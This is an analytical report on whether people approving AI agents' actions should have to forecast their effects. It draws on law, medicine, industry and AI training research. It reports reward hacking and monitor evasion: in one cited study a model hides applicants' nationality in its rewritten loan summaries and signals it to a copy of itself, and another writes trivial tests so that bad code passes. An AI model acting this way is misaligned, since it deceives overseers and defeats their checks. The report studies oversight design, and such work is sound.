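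Guided practice has had mixed results. In two pilot studies, Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024) found that showing people early on how to use an AI's help led to better teamwork than letting them learn at their own pace, but not to better task results (*Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*). In a later study of a logistics task, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) again found better teamwork, and this time guided teams also tended to score higher (*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*). Both papers studied training for working with an AI, which is a different skill from deciding when to stop it.

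*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers a task closer to approval. It reports 409,000 decisions from a short browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players improved over the first couple of commands, then missed more threats toward the end, perhaps because they were hurrying. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. About a third of the commands were threats, and nobody tested whether playing made people better at their own work. Still, the results suggest that a course should concentrate on commands that look harmless, since players already caught most of the obviously destructive ones.

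The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is perhaps the best sign that feedback helps people supervise agents. Participants fixed a much larger share of the hidden defects after seeing their results. None of these findings shows that training carried over to a new model or a different kind of work.

### How automation wears skill away

Training may also have to replace the practice that operators lose when the agent does the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose their skills and their understanding of what is going on. They are then least prepared to step in when it matters most. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same argument about office work, where checking an AI's output takes expertise that people used to gain by doing the work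 themselves.

At the company with the customer database, an engineer who used to delete old records by hand might have discovered the nightly job while restoring a table from the backup. Now the agent writes the commands, and the engineer has no reason to open the backup settings. A colleague who joined last year may never have seen them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It cites research linking prolonged use of automation to lost skills and reduced vigilance, early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of losing touch with the code they review. It also cites a finding that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful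 guide to what it will do.

This evidence makes some loss of skill plausible. But people who rely on a shortcut may still be able to work without it, and brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can foresee the effect of a database command. A direct test would measure how accurately the same operators forecast effects before and after a year of supervising agents, and compare them with a group that kept doing the work by hand.

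Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. They also suggest that poor oversight could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agent to win approvals, and tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth summaries.

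The paper's remedies include regular work without AI, lessons in critically evaluating AI output, planted errors and task rotation. It takes these ideas from research on automation and human behavior, and doesn't test them on people who approve agent actions.

### A training cycle for operators

A sandbox copy of the system can provide much of the feedback that ordinary approval lacks. The trainee forecasts a command's effects, as in the forecasting test. Engineers then run the command there, even if the trainee would have refused it, so the trainee learns within minutes what would have happened overnight or at the end of the month. Research in other fields supports giving quick, accurate feedback, but nobody has tested this exercise on operators.

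Next, the trainee works out why the forecast missed something. For an operator who overlooked the nightly job, it is more useful to learn to check, before any deletion, which copies exist and when they will next change than just to memorize "two in the morning". This step is also an inference. In the forecasting tournament, forecasts that drew on reviews of past mistakes were less accurate than others, probably because people hold such reviews after doing badly, so those data can't show whether reviewing helps.

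Each exercise should differ from the last. After ten deletions in a row, trainees will start checking the backup out of habit, without learning to recognize when the backup matters. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of what people retain from checking AI answers, cites evidence that mixing kinds of problem helps people learn which rule applies. It also implies that people don't necessarily learn more from a more reliable assistant, because they can copy its answers. Trainees should therefore practice and take their tests without the agent's help.

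Practice can include far more harmful commands than real work does, but operators may then overestimate the risk at work. Suppose that 80% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones run a script the agent edited earlier. If half the practice commands are harmful, a command that runs such a script has an 89% chance of being harmful. At work, where one command in a thousand is harmful, the chance is about 0.8%. An operator who still assumes 89% at work will raise many false alarms. The tournament's probability course covered this error, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, so trainers could borrow that lesson.

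Researchers could test whether the whole cycle works by training one group of operators with it while another group spends the same time reading the system's documentation. They could then test both groups on new commands and on a system neither group has seen. A second test three or six months later would show how quickly the ability fades, which a company needs to know before deciding how often operators should requalify.

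Some changes to the model or the company's systems should trigger a retest, even if none is scheduled. A new model may fail in different places, as GPT-4o did. If the company starts keeping a dated backup for each of the last thirty days, operators who learned about the two o'clock deadline will keep refusing deletions that they could now easily reverse.

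## Do other fields require approvers to foresee effects?

The law of war comes closest to requiring a forecast before approval, because the people who plan an attack must consider how much it is likely to harm civilians. Industrial plants teach workers to predict the results of much smaller actions, such as opening a valve. Medicine and European AI law focus more on understanding than on prediction.

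### Estimating harm to civilians

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the main rules for military attacks that may harm civilians. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the likely harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan an attack or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. If they expect excessive harm, they must not attack, and if they discover the risk later, they must cancel or suspend the attack. A requirement only to predict effects would be weaker, because an operator who correctly forecast a disaster could still authorize the action.

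In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), a speaker argued that the duty to take precautions in an attack falls on people who have both the authority and the practical capability to take them. By that standard, an employee who can approve a deletion but can't open the backup settings has the authority but lacks the capability. The speaker added that the duty usually lasts until the attack takes place and sometimes continues during it, so a forecast made in the morning may need to be updated later that day.

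The US armed forces support these judgments with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. A 2009 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, describes it. Analysts first confirm what the target is and look for protected places nearby, such as hospitals. They then check whether the weapon could damage civilian buildings. If so, they look for a different weapon, fuse or direction of attack that would spare those buildings. If some are still at risk, they estimate casualties from the number of people usually inside such a building at that time of day. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision.

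The instruction warns that these estimates don't predict the actual outcome of a strike. For example, nobody can consistently predict secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel at the target. Even a careful forecast can be wrong if the target contains hidden ammunition.

It is hard to tell how well the procedure works, because armed forces often don't find out what their strikes did. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five strikes by the US-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They weren't testing the estimates, and some of the deaths may have resulted from choosing the wrong target. But armed forces can't use the deaths they cause to improve their estimates if they don't learn about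 most of them.

Estimates of weapon damage rely on tests of a limited range of weapons and on data about common types of building. An AI agent, however, can write a command that nobody has run before, for a system that nobody has fully mapped. An operator who answers dozens of prompts a day also has no team of analysts to help predict a command's effects.

### When the weapon chooses the target

In an ordinary airstrike, a person approves a particular target. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may approve only a search, during which the weapon finds and attacks targets by itself. Launching such a weapon resembles approving an AI agent's whole plan or choosing "don't ask again".

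A group of government experts discussing lethal autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal blog post by Aurel Sari, the report defines them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that spots a target and the part that confirms it may change with the circumstances, so people may not be able to say in advance which parts will make up the system. An operator who approves an AI agent's plan has the same difficulty if the agent can bring in other tools or agents while carrying it out.

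In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC regards this as existing law. On this view, users need to know more than how a weapon generally behaves. Similarly, knowing how an AI agent usually behaves doesn't tell an operator what a deletion will do at a particular company.

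Singapore's delegate noted at the same session that the law requires a reasonable expectation in advance, not perfect prediction. Canada suggested adding the word "reasonably" to make this clear. A commander whose sound forecast turns out wrong has therefore still complied. The Brier score, by contrast, penalizes such a forecast, which is one reason for a company to judge operators on many forecasts instead of one.

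A commander can make a weapon's effects easier to foresee by restricting what it may do. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. States could do this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon could make on its own. The draft also called for safeguards to prevent the weapon from significantly changing the limits of its mission without human intervention.

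The same approach would help operators who can't predict an agent's every step. Suppose an operator lets an agent archive up to 100 records in a test database before five o'clock. Nobody can be sure which records the agent will choose, but the operator can foresee the worst result fairly well.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day can be a lawful target, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. For an AI agent, a folder of temporary files is disposable by nature, but whether a customer record is disposable depends on circumstances that can change without any change to the record, such as whether the customer still pays by annual invoice.

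According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair also distinguished between military personnel who pick out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and those who name only a category and leave the system to choose targets within it. In the second case, the system still counts as autonomous. Approving the deletion of 12,000 listed customers is like picking out a specific group. An operator who instead tells an agent to delete "unused" customers has named only a category, and has to predict how the agent will interpret "unused".

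When a weapon acts quickly, people can do little after launch. Singapore's delegate gave the example of an air defense system that has seconds to respond to incoming threats, which leaves a human no time to intervene meaningfully. People have to make any forecast earlier, when they decide where to place the system and what it may shoot at. Military operators can often prepare for a known kind of threat, but an AI agent may meet a problem that nobody anticipated when setting its limits.

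### From "predictable" to "can be understood"

The requirement on users became weaker during the talks. An early draft asked states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch objected in its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that a later draft had dropped this wording. The December draft still called for testing and training so that the relevant people would understand a weapon's limitations and likely effects in different circumstances.

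The draft of July 2026 again included predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In the final week, the chair changed a paragraph on understanding. According to another United Nations transcript, he said it is difficult to ensure that people understand something, so the text would ensure that they *can* understand it. His later summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, uses the same "can understand" wording for a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it.

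A rule that operators must be able to understand an action's effects regulates the design of the approval prompt, whereas a prediction requirement would test the person reading it. If the prompt links to the backup schedule, the operator *can* understand that a deletion will become permanent at two in the morning. That satisfies the rule even if the operator never opens the link.

The chair was right that nobody can guarantee another person's understanding, but an organization can test for it before giving someone authority. A delegate in another United Nations transcript suggested a more practical standard, that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. This standard does not specify how much is enough, which probably differs between a missile battery and a small drone.

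The report doesn't create binding law. Turkey stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a review conference in November 2026 decided only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The existing rules on attacks still apply to autonomous weapons, but the talks have produced no separate system for testing whether users can foresee what a weapon will do.

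### Stop, think, act, review

Industrial self-checking is much closer to the daily work of approving commands. It is one of the methods for reducing human error in the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which is written for department and contractor staff. Workers remember the steps as STAR (stop, think, act, review). *Self-Checking in Work-As-Done*, a practitioner's blog post, explains them.

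The worker first stops to remove distractions and focus on the task. Before acting, the worker checks that the action is appropriate, recalls what result to expect and considers what to do if something else happens. After acting, the worker compares the actual result with the expected one. For example, someone opening a valve might expect the pressure to rise within ten seconds. If the gauge doesn't move, the worker carries out the backup plan instead of opening a second valve.

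Operators could use the same routine without filling in a form. Before approving a restart of the company's website, an operator might predict that the site will be down for thirty seconds and decide to restore the previous version if it is still down after two minutes. The prediction takes a moment, and the operator soon learns whether it was right.

The routine works less well when the harm comes late. After the customer deletion, an operator would see the expected result and conclude that all was well, but the nightly job wouldn't run until hours later. Thinking about what could go wrong might help more than the forecast, because an operator who asks how they would restore the records has a reason to look at the backup.

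The handbook is a guide, so it can't show how many accidents self-checking prevents. Japanese railway workers have a related habit of pointing at a signal or switch and saying its status aloud. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) tested this in a simple laboratory task and found that it reduced errors from 2.38 to 0.38 per 100 actions. But the participants already knew what they were supposed to do. Pointing at a prompt might stop an operator from clicking the wrong button, but it wouldn't help them work out what a script does.

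Plant workers also usually handle equipment they know, often with a written procedure that gives the expected response. An agent may propose a command the operator has never seen, in a part of the system the operator has never used. A company that limits self-checking to a few serious actions could test whether operators really compare the actual result with the expected one by occasionally inserting a mismatched result in a practice system. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays.

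### What patients understand when they sign

Before an operation, a doctor explains the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient agrees or refuses. For consent to be informed, the patient must understand what the doctor expects, but doesn't have to forecast anything independently. A signature is weak evidence of that understanding.

Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009) reviewed research on how well patients understand what they consent to in *Informed Consent: How Much and What Do Patients Understand?* Patients' overall understanding was adequate in only 6 of 21 studies of surgery, and their understanding of the risks was adequate in 5 of 14. These figures count studies, not patients, and researchers disagreed about what was adequate. Still, they make it hard to assume that people who sign a consent form have understood it.

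Doctors can check whether patients understand an operation by asking them to explain it in their own words, a method called teach-back or repeat-back. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink, Prochazka and colleagues randomly assigned 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals to ordinary consent or consent with repeat-back. Patients who repeated the information scored about 71% on a comprehension test, compared with 68% for the others. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

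*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures* (2020), a review of many kinds of intervention by Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, was more encouraging. It found that interactive methods, including conversations in which staff test patients and correct their misunderstandings, improved comprehension more consistently than written material did. The correction may matter as much as the test. If a prediction requirement only rejects a wrong forecast, and nobody explains the mistake as a doctor can, the operator remains as confused as before.

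Like Schulman's AI-written quiz, teach-back can miss errors in the explanation itself, because a patient can accurately repeat a doctor's mistake. This is tolerated in medicine because consent mainly protects the patient's right to decide, while training, licensing and colleagues' checks are supposed to catch the doctor's errors. Companies often want an operator's approval to catch the agent's errors, so they can't rely on the operator repeating what the agent said. Operators also have less time for each decision. A patient may face such a decision a few times in a lifetime, with a doctor who can spend several minutes on it, while an operator may get twenty requests in a morning.

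### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design and supply these systems so that overseers "are enabled", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations and to notice when something goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, guard against automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

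None of this requires an overseer to forecast the effects of a particular action. Suppose an agent proposes to reject 300 job applicants. The overseer may know that the agent often misjudges foreign qualifications, which is the kind of limitation Article 14 refers to, but may not know that approving the list will send 300 rejection emails that evening and delete the applicants' files a week later. The word "enabled" also leaves the same gap as the UN report's "can be understood", since a provider can make understanding possible without anyone achieving it.

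Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. This comes close to a condition on each approval, but the two people only have to check whether the match is correct, not predict what will happen to the person if the police act on it.

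Article 27 of the Act does require a forecast. Before they first use certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private organizations must assess how that use could harm people's fundamental rights. Each assessment covers a way of using the system, so it may apply to thousands of later decisions. It could help an organization choose which actions need a person's approval, but it can't account for facts that arise in a single case.

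These high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments made that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, there will be no enforcement record from which to judge whether Article 14 makes overseers better at their work. Even afterward, Article 14 won't cover many agents. For example, tidying a customer database isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if many invoices depend on the records.

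## Should authorization depend on the operator's forecast?

None of these fields tests a person's forecast before accepting their approval of a single action, so a prediction requirement needs its own argument. The argument has three premises: approval should be able to stop harm, approvers can stop harm only if they can tell harmful effects from harmless ones, and a forecast is evidence that they can. If all three are true, approval from someone who can't forecast an action's effects gives little protection, and a company has a reason not to accept it.

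### Testing the premises

Stopping harm is only one reason to ask for a person's approval. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play in an automated decision. Two are correcting errors and stopping the system in an emergency. The other seven are giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of those it affects, taking the blame, showing that somebody was involved, slowing things down, keeping a job and helping people use the system.

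An operator's forecast is useful mainly for correcting errors and stopping the system. Someone deciding whether an assistant should buy them a $25 lounge pass is spending their own money, so a company should not make them pass a forecasting test first. The requirement makes more sense for employees whose approvals affect other people.

Human review may reduce errors even without a forecast. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had also reviewed the case. The reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases, which could explain some or all of the difference, and many of the accusations they reviewed were still wrong.

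The premise that approvers must be able to tell harmful effects from harmless ones is nearly true. An operator who refuses 3% of actions at random will stop only 3% of the harmful ones. But operators can sometimes recognize a bad action without foreseeing what it will do. A user may notice that they never asked for it. Or a company may have a rule against permanently deleting anything from the live database, so the operator could refuse to delete the 12,000 customer records without knowing about the nightly backup job. Foresight matters when neither the request nor a rule shows whether to approve the action, for instance when the company sometimes deletes old records and somebody asked for a cleanup.

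A company can justify blocking an approval because of a bad forecast more easily than it can justify relying on a good one. If an operator expects a command to delete 300 records and it would delete 12,000, the company has a good reason to stop. A correct forecast is weaker evidence of competence than a wrong one is of incompetence, because an operator can be right about every effect they list and leave out the one that matters, as Ericsson's developers often did. Nobody has yet measured whether operators who forecast well approve fewer harmful actions.

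Even if the premises were entirely true, to judge whether the requirement is worth having, a company would still need to know how burdensome it is and whether a less burdensome measure would prevent the same harm.

### Who should answer for the harm?

A forecast might also make it fairer to hold operators responsible. According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), philosophers usually consider a person morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood the situation well enough. An operator who approves the deletion without knowing about the nightly job helps cause the loss of the records but doesn't understand what the approval will do. A prediction requirement is meant to supply that understanding.

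Faas and colleagues tested how responsible people feel when a system limits their choices. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI grayed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe.

People left with one action made the best decisions, because that action was always right until the last round, when every action led to a crash. They also felt less responsible than people who had two or more actions. Having two, four or six actions made no detectable difference. Participants in every group could reject all the actions, but they did so in under 2% of decisions.

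An approval prompt also offers only one action to accept or reject, so operators may feel just as detached from what they approve. Requiring a forecast would give them more knowledge but the same options. They might feel more responsible if the prompt offered a real alternative, such as marking the records inactive. However, the experiment measured only feelings of responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility.

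Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reject the idea that people can answer only for harm they could foresee. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, and it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She could have foreseen this only by checking each message, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

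Baum and colleagues argue that the operator still owes an explanation to the people affected, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. If her precautions were adequate, she can justify or excuse what happened, and nobody should blame her. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that taking precautions is itself a way of responding to those reasons.

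At the company with the customer database, whoever connected the agent to the live database had that earlier chance. They had weeks to ask how the backup worked, while the operator had only a few minutes. The argument from responsibility therefore supports requiring foresight from the people who set an agent's limits at least as much as from those who answer its authorization prompts.

Baum and colleagues would have people do most of their oversight before the agent starts. The research leader would write down what the agent is for, what limits it must respect, what it should weigh and when it must ask her. Afterward she would look for patterns across many actions and revise her instructions. She might discover, for example, that the agent has declined so many meetings over a week that a student no longer gets any supervision. Someone who correctly forecast the effect of each refusal could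 easily have missed this.

Writing limits in advance is the best alternative to requiring a forecast for every action, but to write useful limits, somebody still has to predict what different kinds of action could do. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out draft instructions on a simulated agent, which would help. When the agent does ask for a decision, the operator still has to know enough to make it. Documents and regular reviews can also create an illusion of control, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, and so could forecast forms.

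The more a company asks of its operators, the easier it becomes to blame them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced that term for people who wrongly take the blame for an automated system they had limited control over, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and gets the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation.

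Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station was steering the ship, because the display showed the station in such small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

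A written forecast could leave a scapegoated operator worse off, since the company would have a document in which the operator put the chance of restoring the records at 95%. But it could protect the operator if it also recorded which facts the company supplied and which ones the operator asked for but didn't get. Operators also need to be able to refuse an action without a penalty. Baum and colleagues point out that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided, so holding an operator answerable doesn't excuse the company or the agent's developer.

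### Training agents on what people can foresee

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a related idea to training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Sometimes it learns to earn the reward in a way its developers never wanted, which is called reward hacking. They tried to prevent hacks that take several steps, where no single step earns the unwanted reward by itself.

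MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits an agent's first step with all the rewards from then until the end of the task, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, though it may give later rewards less weight. MONA credits that step only with *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that pays off later, even one the overseer wouldn't detect, unless the overseer can see why the first step would be useful.

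In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

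In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and raised doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

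The third experiment was a simple grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results from the published data for a version that used a neural network. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA training, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

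The overseer's estimates didn't have to be very accurate. In the grid game, MONA could still work when Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of random error to the estimates, although the agent then sometimes had to plan a few steps ahead. But hacking returned when approval depended on results. In the loan task, they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, and the model being trained learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy.

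Whether authorization depends on the operator's forecast matters for companies that use operators' approvals to train their agents. A sandbox preview can help an operator make a good decision, but rewarding an agent for whatever looks good in a sandbox may teach it plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of deciding approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Methods in which the overseer predicts whether a step will help rank near the top, and letting the agent finish the task in a simulator ranks fifth.

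MONA supports a prediction requirement only by analogy, because it changes what an agent learns to do, while a prediction requirement filters actions the agent has already proposed. Under MONA, an overseer's failure to notice a trick may do no harm, since the agent gets no extra reward for it, but an operator who doesn't know about the nightly job approves the harmful action. MONA also can't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as a command that deletes 12,000 records. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which is good advice for approvals too.

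### Actions that people can't foresee

MONA's main drawback is that an agent may not learn good strategies that people don't understand. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. When they published the method, they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm.

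Heath's experiments suggest that the agent could lose much more performance when the overseer is imperfect. He replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with a trained model. In the best of these runs, the agent still never cheated, but it did what it should only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so too little training may explain much of the problem.

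Operators could also block useful actions whose purpose they don't understand. Requiring them to predict only what an action could damage, not why it will help, reduces this risk. AlphaGo's strange move, for example, could at worst lose a game. If an agent proposes reorganizing a database in a way the operator doesn't understand, the operator can still approve it on a copy, or on the live database if someone has tested a way to undo it. This approach doesn't work for actions that are both hard to understand and impossible to undo. A company that requires forecasts will sometimes block valuable actions of this kind, and will block more as agents' knowledge surpasses that of their operators.

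### Bad decisions, bypasses and better checks

A correct forecast doesn't make an action good, and people in Yan's study often approved clearly described actions they hadn't asked for. The prompt also needs to have operators consider whether they want the effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the prompt explain what additional access the request would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists.

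People may also avoid a slow check altogether. Schulman expected pressure to drop his version of the requirement because it would be slow. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. In June 2026, the share of users who had written rules to let commands run without asking was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Those prompts take one keystroke to answer, so a form that takes a minute would give users a stronger reason to avoid it.

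If a company prevents people from turning off the check, the resulting delay may do harm. In 2006 and 2007, two Philadelphia hospitals ran a randomized trial of a software alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual practice. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had received necessary treatment too late. A prediction requirement should therefore cover few actions and include an emergency exception, and someone should review each use of the exception afterward.

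Automated checks are a reason to doubt that people should do this work at all. Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands in its trial than people did, so the automated check should run first for dangers that are visible in the command. A company could also give an automated check the backup schedule and other facts that operators now have to find, which would leave less for human forecasts to add.

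People still make some of the hardest decisions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the prompts arrive when the agent is already having trouble. Anthropic also advises people to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic gives no evidence that people review such changes better than the automated check does, and its trial is a reason to doubt that they do. The advice makes sense for a reviewer who knows the system and takes time to think. But a company that follows the advice relies on the reviewer's ability to foresee effects, so it has good reason to test that ability.

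### When would the requirement pay for itself?

Nobody has measured how a prediction requirement affects approvals of harmful agent actions, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of proposed actions are harmful and that the requirement raises the share of these that operators stop by 20 percentage points, for example from 30% to 50%. Also suppose that each check costs $10 in working time and that the requirement leads operators to wrongly refuse an extra 3% of good actions, each worth $500.

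Of every 1,000 actions, 10 are harmful, and operators stop two more of these under the requirement. The checks cost $10,000. Operators also refuse about 30 more of the 990 good actions, which loses $14,850. Stopping the two harmful actions therefore costs the company $24,850, so the requirement saves money if a harmful action costs more than about $12,400 on average.

In general, let *p* be the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the extra share of harmful actions that operators stop, *c* the cost of a check, *r* the extra share of good actions they refuse and *V* the value of a good action. The break-even cost of a harmful action is then [*c* + (1 − *p*)*rV*] ÷ (*pd*). The table shows how this cost changes when one assumption changes.

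| Change | Break-even cost of a harmful action |
|---|---|
| None | $12,400 |
| Refusing a good action only delays it, at a cost of $25 | $5,400 |
| Operators stop 5 points more harmful actions, not 20 | $49,700 |
| One action in 1,000 is harmful, not one in 100 | $125,000 |
| An automated check first removes 89% of harmful actions | $113,000 |

If an automated check performs as well as Anthropic's did in its trial, only 1.1 harmful actions per 1,000 reach the operators, who would stop 0.22 more of them. They would still have to check nearly all the good actions, so the threshold is about nine times higher. The real threshold could be even higher, because the harmful actions that get past an automated check may be harder for people to spot.

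The experiment by Hossain and colleagues tested a display rather than a forecast, but it provides some real numbers for comparison. Compared with a short description, their ledger lowered approvals of unsafe proposals by about 31 percentage points and of legitimate ones by about 6, and added 17 seconds to the median decision. If 1% of actions were harmful, good actions were worth $500 and working time cost $60 an hour, the ledger would break even if each harmful action caused about $9,500 in damage. Wrongly refused actions would make up 99% of the ledger's cost. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that a company should worry more about wrong refusals than about the added time.

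An average also hides the difference between a scratch file and a customer database, so a company should do the calculation separately for each kind of action. If 200 of the deleted customers pay $1,000 a year by invoice, the missing invoices alone would come to $200,000, which is above every threshold in the table. Almost no mistake with a scratch file would reach even the lowest threshold.

### Which form suits which action?

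A company has to decide which actions need a person's authorization before it chooses what form the forecast requirement takes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. If the categories are too broad, the software blocks safe actions, and if they are too narrow, somebody has to keep updating them.

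*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing whose agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before changing anything else in the user's home directory, because an agent could rewrite its own permissions there. They must also ask before submitting a job.

The three forms of the prediction requirement suit different parts of what remains.

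| Form | Stakes | Reversibility | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators qualify in advance | Moderate | Someone can usually repair a mistake | Dozens of actions a day |
| Operators answer questions about each action | High | Repair is costly or has a deadline | A few a day, mostly of familiar kinds |
| Operators record a forecast for each action | Very high, or unknown | There may be no way back | A few a week |

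Qualifying operators in advance is the only form of the requirement that adds no time to each approval, so it is the only practical one for frequent actions. It can't ensure that operators think about a particular action, but this matters less if they can repair a mistake.

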